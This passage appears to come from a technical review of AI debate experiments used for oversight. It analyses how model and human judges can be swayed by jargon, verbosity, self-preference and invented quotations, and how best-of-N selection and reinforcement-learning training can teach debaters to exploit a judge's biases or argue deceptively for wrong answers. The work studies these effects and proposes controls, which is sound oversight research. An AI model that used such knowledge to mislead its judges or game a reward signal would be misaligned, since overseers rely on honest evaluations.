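| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
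| Verbosity | Adds another reason with supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

None of the techniques had a significant effect alone, even before correcting for the four tests. Each technique had 72 to 76 readers, too few to reliably detect an effect of this size. The study also found no evidence that one technique worked better than another (p = 0.956), so verbosity's larger estimate may be due to chance.

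Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence verdicts even when the evidence in the story stays the same. But the verbosity version gave readers a reason and facts that the plain version left out, so some people may reasonably have changed their minds because they had more evidence. The jargon version is the purest test of wording because it kept the same facts, and its effect is uncertain.

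The overall shift of 8.6 points is easier to trust than the study's result on speaking order, because the study altered both sides of each story equally often, so a story with an obvious culprit would not favour the altered side. It is less clear how much a debater gains by using a technique instead of plain wording. People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a technique and 49.7% when the opponent did, and the reported shift is half of this 17.2-point difference. However, of the 72 people who read unaltered debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker, so using a technique did not raise the first speaker's share.

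The statistical model assumes that a technique helps either side by the same amount in log-odds and predicts 61.0% for the unaltered debates, compared with the observed 70.8%. With so few readers, chance could explain the difference. The results are therefore better evidence that the techniques favour one side over the other than that they improve on a plain argument.

The debates also gave people little help in finding the culprit. Accuracy, calculated from the published groups, was about 51% for both altered and unaltered debates. The techniques helped the true side as often as the false one, so average accuracy did not fall. When people are close to guessing, a small effect can change many verdicts. The estimated effect was 0.37 in log-odds, which would move verdicts by only about 3 percentage points if people were otherwise right 90% of the time.

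The opponent's speeches stayed the same in the altered versions, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon into plain English. In a real debate it would have an incentive to do both, which might reduce the effect.

Of the 297 people who read altered debates, 88 correctly identified the side that used a technique. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a technique may help people resist it, but people were asked to identify the side only after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. These 88 people were also no more accurate than the others about who the culprit was.

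In the detective-story experiment, participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, but in the trials by Khan and colleagues, confident verdicts on debates were usually correct. Khan's judges had training and could see which quotations were genuine, while the detective-story participants had only a short practice round and no verified quotes.

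### Why the model verdicts do not give a rate of bias

Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, also judged the 68 debates, and Liu and colleagues used these verdicts to decide which debates to keep. They kept an altered debate if at least one model shifted towards the altered side, compared with its verdict on the unaltered debate, and none shifted away from it. Otherwise, they generated another version.

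This rule would produce apparent bias even if the models changed their verdicts at random. Suppose three of the six initially chose the side that will use the technique, three chose its opponent, and each model has a 10% chance of changing its verdict. There is a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance that none of the first three shifts away from the side, and a 27% chance that at least one of the other three shifts towards it. About 20% of debates would then pass by chance. The researchers could keep generating versions until one passed, and the published verdicts would only move towards the side using the technique.

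Effects also varied between versions of the same technique. In the story about a stolen trophy, five of six models judged the unaltered debate correctly. In two altered versions, the false side used jargon. One version changed one of the five correct verdicts, and the other changed all five. The second result shows that a particular jargon-heavy argument can mislead all five models, but not how often jargon does so.

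The selection rule affects the human result differently. It didn't use people's verdicts, so it could not by itself have created a shift in them. But the 8.6-point shift comes from debates that had already moved at least one model, and unselected debates might move people less. The rule would also have made the planned comparison between people and models unfair.

### Verified quotes and rubrics

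A more direct control is to give the judge a way to check claims. Khan and colleagues did this by marking verified quotations, but their judges sometimes believed unverified ones despite being instructed not to. They call this sycophancy and list it among the judges' biases, but do not report how often it occurred. They revised the prompt to reduce it.

A judge that believed invented quotations would help the debaters that used them most. GPT-4-Turbo invented fewer quotations than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo when debating, so such a judge might make GPT-4-Turbo's lead in persuasiveness look smaller than it should. Believing invented quotations could also lower the judge's accuracy, because a debater defending a wrong answer has more reason to invent evidence.

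Experimenters could have the program that checks quotations remove unverified ones before the judge reads the transcript, or send them back to the debater for correction, instead of relying on the judge to follow instructions. Sending them back would be fairer to a debater that had changed one word of a genuine quotation.

Evidence is harder to check when the debate is not about a short story. A program can find out whether a cited study exists, but someone still has to decide whether it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates the citations of AI research assistants. It has model judges assess specific factual criteria instead of overall quality, and uses human review to calibrate them. A debate judge could similarly decide whether each quotation supports the claim beside it before choosing a winner.

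A rubric that scores general quality is a weaker safeguard. In the detective-story study, a model judge scored each side from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including evidence and argumentation, and a debate passed if both sides scored at least 27 out of 30. All 68 debates passed, including the 16 in which one side was told to use a fallacy. The judge may have noticed some of the fallacies and lowered the argumentation score, because a side could score 2 for argumentation and still pass with full marks for everything else. A minimum score for argumentation would have prevented clear writing and good manners from making up for bad logic.

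## Judges that favour text from their own model family

Self-preference helps only debaters built on the judge's own model or a closely related one, whereas a confident tone or an invented citation can help any debater. Self-preference can therefore distort a comparison between models even when their arguments match in length and tone.

A judge that often picks its own text is not necessarily biased, because its text may be better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two cases by using mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming exercises, all of which have known answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. When exactly one answer was correct, the study classed a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that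 answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

Strong models' preference for their own solutions was mostly legitimate. On mathematics problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it preferred its own. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own solution when it was wrong.

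This method does not carry over directly to debates, because a debater can argue well for a wrong answer. Preferring the stronger argument is not self-preference, but an answer key doesn't show which argument is stronger. Experimenters need another standard, such as the verdicts of people or of judges from unrelated model families.

### Measuring self-preference against human votes

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena as the standard. They had eight of the models in that dataset judge pairs that included one of their own answers, and defined the bias as

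$$P(\text{judge picks own}\mid\text{voter picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks other}\mid\text{voter picks other})$$

A score of 0 means the judge agrees with voters equally often whether they favour its answer or the other one. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%), but with 118 of the 278 votes against them (42.5%). Its score of 0.52 was the highest of the eight.

In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the list immediately. The voter preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, but GPT-4, as judge, preferred its own. Neither answer contained a mistake, so the disagreement was about style.

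However, even an unbiased judge can get a high score, because voters make mistakes. Suppose that GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and that voters recognise the better answer 90% of the time. They would then vote for GPT-4 in 86% of pairs, close to the 88% in the data. Most votes against GPT-4 would be errors, so a perfect judge would agree with only 32% of them, compared with 99% of the votes for GPT-4. Its score would be 0.67.

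The 95% is only an assumption, but the 90% is plausible, because two such voters would agree on 82% of pairs and the experts in the study by Zheng and colleagues agreed on 81%. The same errors would give negative scores to models whose answers usually lose, and three of the eight models had slightly negative scores. GPT-4 may well favour its own style, but 0.52 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

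### Familiar text and recognised text

Judges don't normally know who wrote a text, so self-preference needs some other explanation. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges prefer familiar text, and they measure familiarity by perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, this is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

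The researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judges' preferences with the voters' in each group. Five of six open models preferred answers with lower perplexity, four of them more strongly than the voters did. For four of the six, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But clear, conventional writing also tends to have low perplexity, and the researchers did not vary perplexity while keeping quality fixed. They also could not get perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score.

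*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), proposes that judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4 distinguished its own news summaries from those written by people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more strongly.

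The researchers also told judges which model had written each summary, but sometimes swapped the names. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the names made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2. Debate transcripts should therefore leave out model names, as those of Khan and colleagues do.

A judge that favours only text it recognises as its own might show no bias towards a debater that is a different model from the same family. If the judge instead favours familiar text, it could prefer any debater with similar training, including one from another company.

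### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

A judge that could not solve a problem may also struggle to evaluate solutions to it, so a judge that picks its own wrong answer might have picked a similar one from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer.

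One study tested for self-preference on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and an opponent's was better. It measured the probability that the judge gave to its own answer. It then replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question, kept the opponent's answer, and measured the probability that the judge gave to the replacement. It counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

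Across 37,448 comparisons, this left 10.4% of the self-preference that the usual method would report. The table shows how much the results varied.

| Judge | Task | Probability given to own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | +6.5 |
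| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The QuALITY results are the most relevant to debate because several debate experiments use QuALITY stories. Two of the three judges tested on QuALITY favoured other models' mistakes over their own. GPT-4 did the same with news summaries from one of the datasets that Panickssery and colleagues had used, so its apparent preference for its own summaries may have been ordinary error. The rerun on those summaries doesn't explain why self-preference rose with self-recognition in the fine-tuned models.

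The large excesses on mathematics and factual questions are harder to dismiss, although the mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction, so current judges might show more of it than these models from 2023 to 2025.

The correction could also remove too much or too little, because one of the two answers may have been much closer to correct even though both were worse than the opponent's. If some replacement answers came from the judge's own model family, the subtraction would also remove any preference for that family. The 10.4% therefore describes a preference for the judge's own text over other models' text, and could understate any advantage shared by models in the same family.

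Chen and colleagues found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the corrected measure, found that reasoning helped inconsistently and that Qwen models often became more biased when they reasoned. Asking a debate judge to reason before its verdict therefore doesn't reliably prevent self-preference.

### Judges that share another model's mistakes

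*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), tested whether judges favour similar models as well as their own. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each model was to each judge:

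$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and higher values mean they tend to make the same mistakes.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% to 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each of the nine judges.

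Much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family could come from shared beliefs. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct, whoever wrote it. In a debate, the experimenters assign the answers, so a shared mistake helps whichever debater has to defend it. If the debaters then swap answers, the other debater gets the same help, and the effect on their win rates cancels out. The mistake can still lower the judge's accuracy. The effect of a shared style of writing or arguing does not cancel, because the debater keeps that style after the swap.

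### Effects in self-play, cross-play and consultancy

In self-play, the same model argues both sides, so self-preference cancels if the judge favours the model's writing equally on each. It could cancel only partly if the model writes less naturally when it has to defend a false answer. A judge that favours familiar text would then favour the true answer for a reason unrelated to the evidence. Experimenters who can read the judge's token probabilities could check whether the true and false sides differ in perplexity.

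In cross-play, where different models debate each other, a judge's preference for text like its own gives an advantage to the debater that resembles it. If the preference adds $h$ to that debater's log-odds of winning, the debater's rating rises by about $174h$ Elo points relative to its opponent. With $h=0.2$, it would win 55% of debates against an equally good opponent and appear 35 points stronger. Swapping the debaters' order or the answers they defend does not remove this advantage, because the favoured model keeps its style.

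A judge's preference for its own model family makes its accuracy too high if the debater from that family always argues for the correct answer, and too low if the other debater always does. Alternating which debater argues for the correct answer makes the comparison fair but, as with position bias, does not restore the accuracy lost to the preference.

Consultancy has no opponent to cancel or compete with the advantage. Suppose the judge's log-odds of believing the consultant are $u$ when the consultant is correct and $v$ when it is wrong, and that extra trust in its own family adds $t$ to both. With $s$ as the logistic function,

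$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = \frac{s(u+t)+1-s(v+t)}{2}$$

The table starts with a judge that accepts the answers of 80% of correct consultants and 40% of wrong ones. It compares this with a self-play debate, which scores 76% regardless of the judge's preference.

| Extra trust $t$ | Believes a correct consultant | Believes a wrong consultant | Consultancy accuracy | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
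| 0 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 52.4% | 67.2% | 8.8 |
| 1 | 91.6% | 64.4% | 63.6% | 12.4 |

Extra trust lowers accuracy here because this judge already believed consultants too often, so its rate of believing wrong consultants rises more than its rate of believing correct ones. Extra trust could make a suspicious judge more accurate. If the judge believed 60% of correct consultants and 20% of wrong ones, extra trust of 0.5 would raise its accuracy from 70% to 71%.

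Self-preference could make debate's advantage over consultancy look larger than it is. This is an inference rather than an experimental finding, but published work has the conditions for it. When Khan and colleagues compared judges, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments for every protocol. Debate's advantage over consultancy grew as the judges became stronger, and the strongest judge was also GPT-4-Turbo. Stronger judges may make better use of a debate, but the same pattern would appear if a judge trusted consultancies written by its own model.

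An experiment could test for self-preference using consultants and judges from two model families. Each consultant would argue for the correct answer and for the wrong one on every question, and both judges would read the same finished transcripts. The experimenters would calculate how much more often each judge believes the first family's consultant than the second family's, then subtract the second judge's figure from the first judge's. This would remove differences in the consultants' skill, but the experimenters would need a further adjustment if one judge reacted more strongly to skill than the other. A judge with self-preference should favour its own family's consultant both when it argues for the correct answer and when it argues for the wrong one. If the judge favoured it only when it argued for the correct answer, the judge might just follow its own model's explanations better.

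### Twenty debaters and three judges

Khan and colleagues checked whether judges favoured debaters from their own model family in a tournament of 20 debaters. GPT-4-Turbo judged the 40 matches first, and then Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Some rankings changed, but the researchers found no clear sign of this preference.

Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked lower when Claude 2.1 judged (seventh) than when GPT-4-Turbo did (fourth). The researchers attribute this to GPT-4-Turbo's role in choosing the best-of-N arguments. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 may have benefited from favouritism, since it ranked fourteenth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged and sixteenth with either of the other judges.

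Win rates are a more sensitive test than ranks. The next table shows averages of the published rates for the matches between OpenAI's debaters and Anthropic's Claude models.

| Matches | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against Claude 2.1 (six matches) | 55.2% | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate against Claude 2.1 or 1.3 (six matches) | 40.1% | 44.2% | 33.4% |

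GPT-4-Turbo did 2.5 points worse with itself as judge than with Claude 2.1, the opposite of what would happen if judges favoured their own family. The standard error of this difference, based on 3,492 debates in six matches, is at most about 1.2 points if the debates are independent, but it may be somewhat larger because the same 291 questions recur in every match. A sample of this size would usually reveal a gap of 3 or 4 points, which would arise from a moderate bias in which each judge raised its own side's win rate by about 2 points.

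A larger problem is that GPT-4-Turbo had selected arguments or critiques in five of the six matches, which may have hidden a preference for its own side. In the remaining match, where neither debater had such help, GPT-4-Turbo won 58.2% with itself as judge and 60.7% with Claude 2.1 as judge. This difference is again the reverse of favouritism, but with 582 debates its 95% interval extends almost 6 points either way. A gap of more than about 3 points in the direction of favouritism is therefore unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out a smaller one, or a preference offset by some other difference between the judges.

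In the second row of the table, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave its own debaters a higher win rate than the other judges did in all six matches, which may reflect its weakness as a judge rather than favouritism. These debaters mostly lost, and a weaker judge pulls every result towards 50%, which would raise their win rate. In a match between two GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters, where family preference cannot matter, best-of-16 beat a single sample 77.4% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 64.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

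In the tournament's six matches of that kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo's log-odds were on average about 63% as far from even as Claude 2.1's. Shrinking Claude 2.1's log-odds in the other six matches by the same proportion predicts a win rate of 43.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo's debaters, close to the 44.2% they had with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. Their lower win rate under GPT-4-Turbo needs a further explanation. Self-preference is a poor one, because they also had a higher win rate under Claude 2.1 than under GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo may have been stricter about their unverified quotations.

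### Controls for self-preference

Swapping which model defends the truth prevents self-preference from systematically raising or lowering accuracy in cross-play. Khan and colleagues did this in every match. The swap does not remove the bias from Elo ratings, so a tournament also needs a judge from a different model family than any of the debaters.

In the 2025 study of moral dilemmas by Carro and colleagues, the only judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of the four debaters was Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's rating may therefore include a family advantage, and the questions had no correct answers to check the rating against. Agarwal and Khanna used a judge from the same family as both debaters, so neither debater had a family advantage over the other.

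Using a judge from a different company is also a weak guarantee of independence. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so strong judges from different companies may still share preferences. Experimenters could choose the judge with the lowest $\kappa_p$ relative to the debaters, although agreement on multiple-choice questions may not reflect similarity of style. They would also have to avoid a judge that differs from the debaters because it is worse at the task.

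Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving less weight to a judge when a text is especially familiar to it, but they did not test this. Averaging the win rates from three judges would reduce one judge's bias to a third if the other two had none. With a majority vote, the biased judge decides the result only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 30% of debates, a 10-point shift in its verdicts would move the majority by about 3 points. The true effect is probably larger, because judges disagree most on close debates, where a bias is also most likely to change a verdict.

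Khan and colleagues' combined Elo ratings work like a panel because they pool win rates from all three judges. Two of those judges came from OpenAI, so pooling would not have removed a preference they shared. Roytburg and colleagues used a more varied panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and required at least two of them to agree on which open-ended answer was better. They warn that even a panel of neutral models may share other biases.

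Paraphrasing addresses style directly. A third model rewrites both sides' arguments before the judge reads them, so the same model words both. Roytburg and colleagues describe a version by Mahbub and Feng, who replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to QuALITY questions. In a debate, the program would have to leave quotations untouched, or the judge could no longer rely on them to match the story. The rewriting model might also strengthen a weak argument or make a precise one vague, which would change the debaters' ratings for reasons unrelated to self-preference.

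In self-play, neither side has a family advantage, so a large change in accuracy after paraphrasing would suggest that the rewriting had altered the arguments or removed some other cue, such as a confident tone. If accuracy stayed the same in self-play but models from the judge's family won less often in cross-play, self-preference would be the likely reason. Paraphrasing would still leave each model's choice of evidence and order of points unchanged, and a judge may favour those too.

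## Debaters selected or trained to please a biased judge

When debaters aren't tuned to a judge, its biases act only on differences that already exist between their arguments, but selection and training create new ones. An experimenter who keeps the arguments a judge favors most also keeps any irrelevant features it favors, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to produce more of those features.

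Suppose that a scoring model gives points for good evidence and for an irrelevant feature such as length, and that the two vary independently between candidate arguments, each with a normal distribution. If the feature accounts for a share $r$ of the variance in scores, the best of $N$ candidates will on average have

$$\sqrt{r}\,m_N$$

standard deviations more of it than a typical candidate. Here $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. With $r=0.1$ and a standard deviation of 20 words, the winning argument would be 6 or 7 words longer than average with 4 candidates and 11 words longer with 16.

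In this model, length accounts for 10% of the improvement in score however many candidates there are, so best-of-N increases the effect of the bias without reducing the share that comes from evidence. Training can increase length's share because it changes what the debater writes. If adding words is easier to learn than finding better quotations, length can account for most of the improvement.

### How best-of-N chooses an argument

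Khan and colleagues used best-of-N with up to 32 candidates. For each argument in a debate, the procedure has five steps.

1. The debater writes $N$ candidates. The program separates each one from the model's hidden reasoning and checks its quotations.
2. The debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's argument for this round does not exist yet. The program fills the gap with a dummy reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
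3. The scoring model, GPT-4-Turbo, reads the debate so far, one candidate and the dummy reply. Like the judge, it cannot see the story. It has to answer with the single letter A or B.
4. The candidate's score is the log probability of the letter its debater is defending. If that letter is not among the five most probable tokens, the score is −100.
5. The program scores the other candidates in the same way, keeps the highest and discards the rest.

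In one example, the debater had to show that a narrator did not see a man called Gorb as a hero. Two candidates scored −0.00015 and −0.048, or probabilities of 99.98% and 95.3%. The lower-scoring candidate quoted the narrator's admission that he can appreciate Gorb's cleverness. Both probabilities are high because the dummy reply doesn't argue back, but the program uses only the ranking.

Because the reply is a dummy, the score also does not depend on how well a new claim will hold up against a real answer. A misleading quotation does not lower the debater's score at this stage, even if the real opponent can expose it in the next round.

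The sampling temperature rose with the number of candidates, $N$. Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 for single arguments, 0.8 for up to 16 candidates, and 1.0 for 32. GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive beyond 16 candidates, and they suggest that the higher temperature may have made its arguments too varied.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues had each of the 20 debaters from their tournament debate a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher Elo ratings. These debaters were better at defending both answers, but their advantage was larger for the correct one. With consultants, judge accuracy instead fell as win rate rose. The researchers suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers, so selection mostly helps them find deceptive arguments for wrong ones.

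Some of the fall in consultancy follows from arithmetic. Let $W$ be the consultant's win rate, averaged over correct and incorrect assignments. Even if the judge believes every correct consultant, a win rate above 50% means that it also believes some incorrect ones, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1.5 - W \qquad \text{for } W \ge 0.5$$

Judge accuracy can be at most 75% when a consultant wins 75% of the time, and at most 60% when it wins 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Accuracy had to be low at that point, whatever made the consultants convincing. Self-play debate doesn't limit accuracy in this way, because each copy wins half the time on average. The opposite trends are therefore weaker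 evidence about the quality of the arguments than they first appear.

### Whether a shared bias could produce the rising trend

A bias that both debaters can exploit equally would not explain the published rise in debate accuracy. A judge's preference for length or tone acts like extra evidence for the side whose argument is longer or has more of the preferred tone, so its effect on accuracy depends on the difference between the two sides. If best-of-N makes both sides' arguments longer by the same amount, that difference stays the same and so does accuracy, even though both debaters would get higher ratings against weaker opponents.

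The bias could still raise the judge's accuracy if the true side can exploit it more easily. For example, a judge is right 62% of the time if its evidence favours the truth by 0.5 in log-odds. If selection then adds 1.0 in favour of the true side and 0.6 in favour of the false side through length or tone, accuracy rises to 71% even though neither side has found better evidence. This might happen if the true side has more material to write about, or if a model writes more fluently when it defends the answer it would give on its own.

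Some evidence points against this. GPT-4-Turbo's scores for the 16 candidates varied more when the debater was defending the wrong answer, so there were more weak arguments to discard on that side. Best-of-N should also remove concessions, which would make the false side harder to beat and so lower accuracy. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, which give the judge information it could not get otherwise.

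Khan and colleagues also tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges, in an experiment with 32 questions and 519 judgements. Model judges had rated Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 at 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 at −60. Human accuracy in debate was lower with either of them than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters. People did not help select the arguments, so the link between persuasiveness and accuracy does not depend entirely on the preferences of model judges.

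However, the two weaker debaters gave very similar results with human judges, despite the 139-point gap in their Elo ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. Part of an Elo rating may therefore reflect features that only model judges reward. The human comparison provides little evidence about the effect of best-of-N selection, because the debaters used different base models, and the base model affected persuasiveness more than best-of-N did.

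A more direct check would compare the length and tone of the true and false sides as $N$ increases. If length and tone changed equally on both sides while accuracy rose, neither would be likely to explain the rise. Khan and colleagues' word limits leave less room for the sides to differ in length, but do not restrict tone.

### Changing the scoring model

GPT-4-Turbo was both the scoring model and the main judge, so best-of-N selection may have favoured arguments that suited its preferences. To test this, Khan and colleagues repeated the selection with GPT-4-Base as the scoring model and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Judge accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debaters' ratings. They attribute this to the two models having different preferences, and recommend using the same model for scoring and judging to maximise accuracy.

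The result is hard to interpret because GPT-4-Base may have been worse at recognising good arguments. It is less clear that its strong preference for A was a cause. All the candidates for one argument appear in the same position, so a fixed bonus for A shifts their scores together without changing their ranking. The preference could still affect the selection if it pushed the other letter out of the five most probable tokens, because every candidate would then score −100 and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

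Khan and colleagues also plotted the new accuracies against out-of-date ratings from the original tournament. A different scoring model could have changed how persuasive each debater was, a limitation they acknowledge.

Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy still rose with the debaters' ratings when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had selected. The effect therefore does not require arguments selected to please the judge's own model. All three models could share a bias toward long or confident arguments, but that would explain the trend only if the bias helped the side arguing for the correct answer more.

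The two tests make it unlikely that the trend exists only because GPT-4-Turbo was selecting for itself, though matching the models may have made the trend steeper. Experimenters could find out how much steeper by using an equally capable scoring model from another company and measuring the ratings again.

### Training debaters through self-play

Best-of-N leaves the debater's weights unchanged. In 2023, Anthropic changed them by fine-tuning Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. Two copies of the debater each wrote one argument about a hidden QuALITY passage without seeing the other's. The reward was the difference between the judge's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) for the two answers, positive for the winner and negative for the loser.

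The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, and best-of-N sampling raised them further, while the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but the researchers were also training the judge on the correct answers during those steps, and the figures pool debaters of all strengths. For a given version of the judge, they found no strong relationship between the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy, so it is unclear whether training debaters to win made the debates more informative.

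Arnesen and colleagues did find such a relationship. They first trained their debater, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, 564 from human debaters and the rest from GPT-4-Turbo in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts and confidence levels from debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to exploit.

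The debates had two turns, and both sides wrote simultaneously. To collect training data, one debater wrote two versions of its opening speech. The debate continued separately from each version, and the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech in each continuation, which produced four finished debates. The reward for an opening speech was the judge's confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the two debates that contained the speech. The reward for a second speech came from the single debate that contained it.

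The researchers then used a form of direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two texts more probable and the worse one less probable. The standard method only records which text won. Theirs also used the size of the difference between the rewards $C_1$ and $C_2$, with $s$ again as the logistic function:

$$P(\text{speech 1 preferred}) = s\big(\gamma(C_1-C_2)\big)$$

For debate, $\gamma$ is 7. If a longer or more assertive speech raises the judge's confidence from 60% to 62%, the target preference is 53.5%. If a well-chosen quotation raises it from 60% to 80%, the target preference is 80%. A small bias therefore has little effect on the target for any one pair, but the effect can add up if the bias favors the same kind of speech in many of the 7,512 pairs in each of the two training rounds.

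On 433 test questions, the debater's win rate against an average version of itself rose from 31% before this training to 67% after. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points ($p<10^{-6}$). The researchers did not reward the debater for judge accuracy or train the judge on the debater's speeches.

They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, all of which use speeches from a model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over training, and separately for questions where the initial debater, given a choice of sides, preferred the correct answer and those where it preferred the wrong one.

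| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Debater preferred the correct answer | Debater preferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, then the scores are averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

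Consultants also became more persuasive, winning about 50% of the time instead of 36%, but accuracy did not rise. The ceiling that limited accuracy with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants does not apply at these win rates, so this is a fairer comparison of what models learn from the two kinds of training.

Most of debate's lead over single consultancy came from hearing both sides. The judge was just as accurate with one-turn debates, where neither side could answer the other. One-turn debates also allow a cleaner test of training against an opponent, because they look identical to double consultancy to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant. A general bias in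 the judge would affect both formats, so training against an opponent probably taught the debaters something more useful.

The last two columns of the table help show whether the truth is easier to argue for because the model believes it. Accuracy rose with the debater's skill even on questions where the debater had preferred the wrong answer ($p<10^{-4}$). If debaters argued more fluently or confidently for answers they believed, training should have favoured the false side on those questions. The result makes this explanation less likely, although the side a debater chooses is only a rough measure of what it believes.

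### Longer speeches or better ones

Arnesen and colleagues controlled for position bias by randomising the order in which the judge saw the debaters. This could have added noise to the rewards if the order differed between two speeches in a pair.

To see how the speeches changed, they measured the use of quotations and tested the debaters on another judge. Neither measure shows whether the speeches grew longer. Most speeches in the published transcripts break off mid-sentence, both before and after training, which suggests that a fixed cap kept their length roughly constant. If so, length cannot explain much of the gain.

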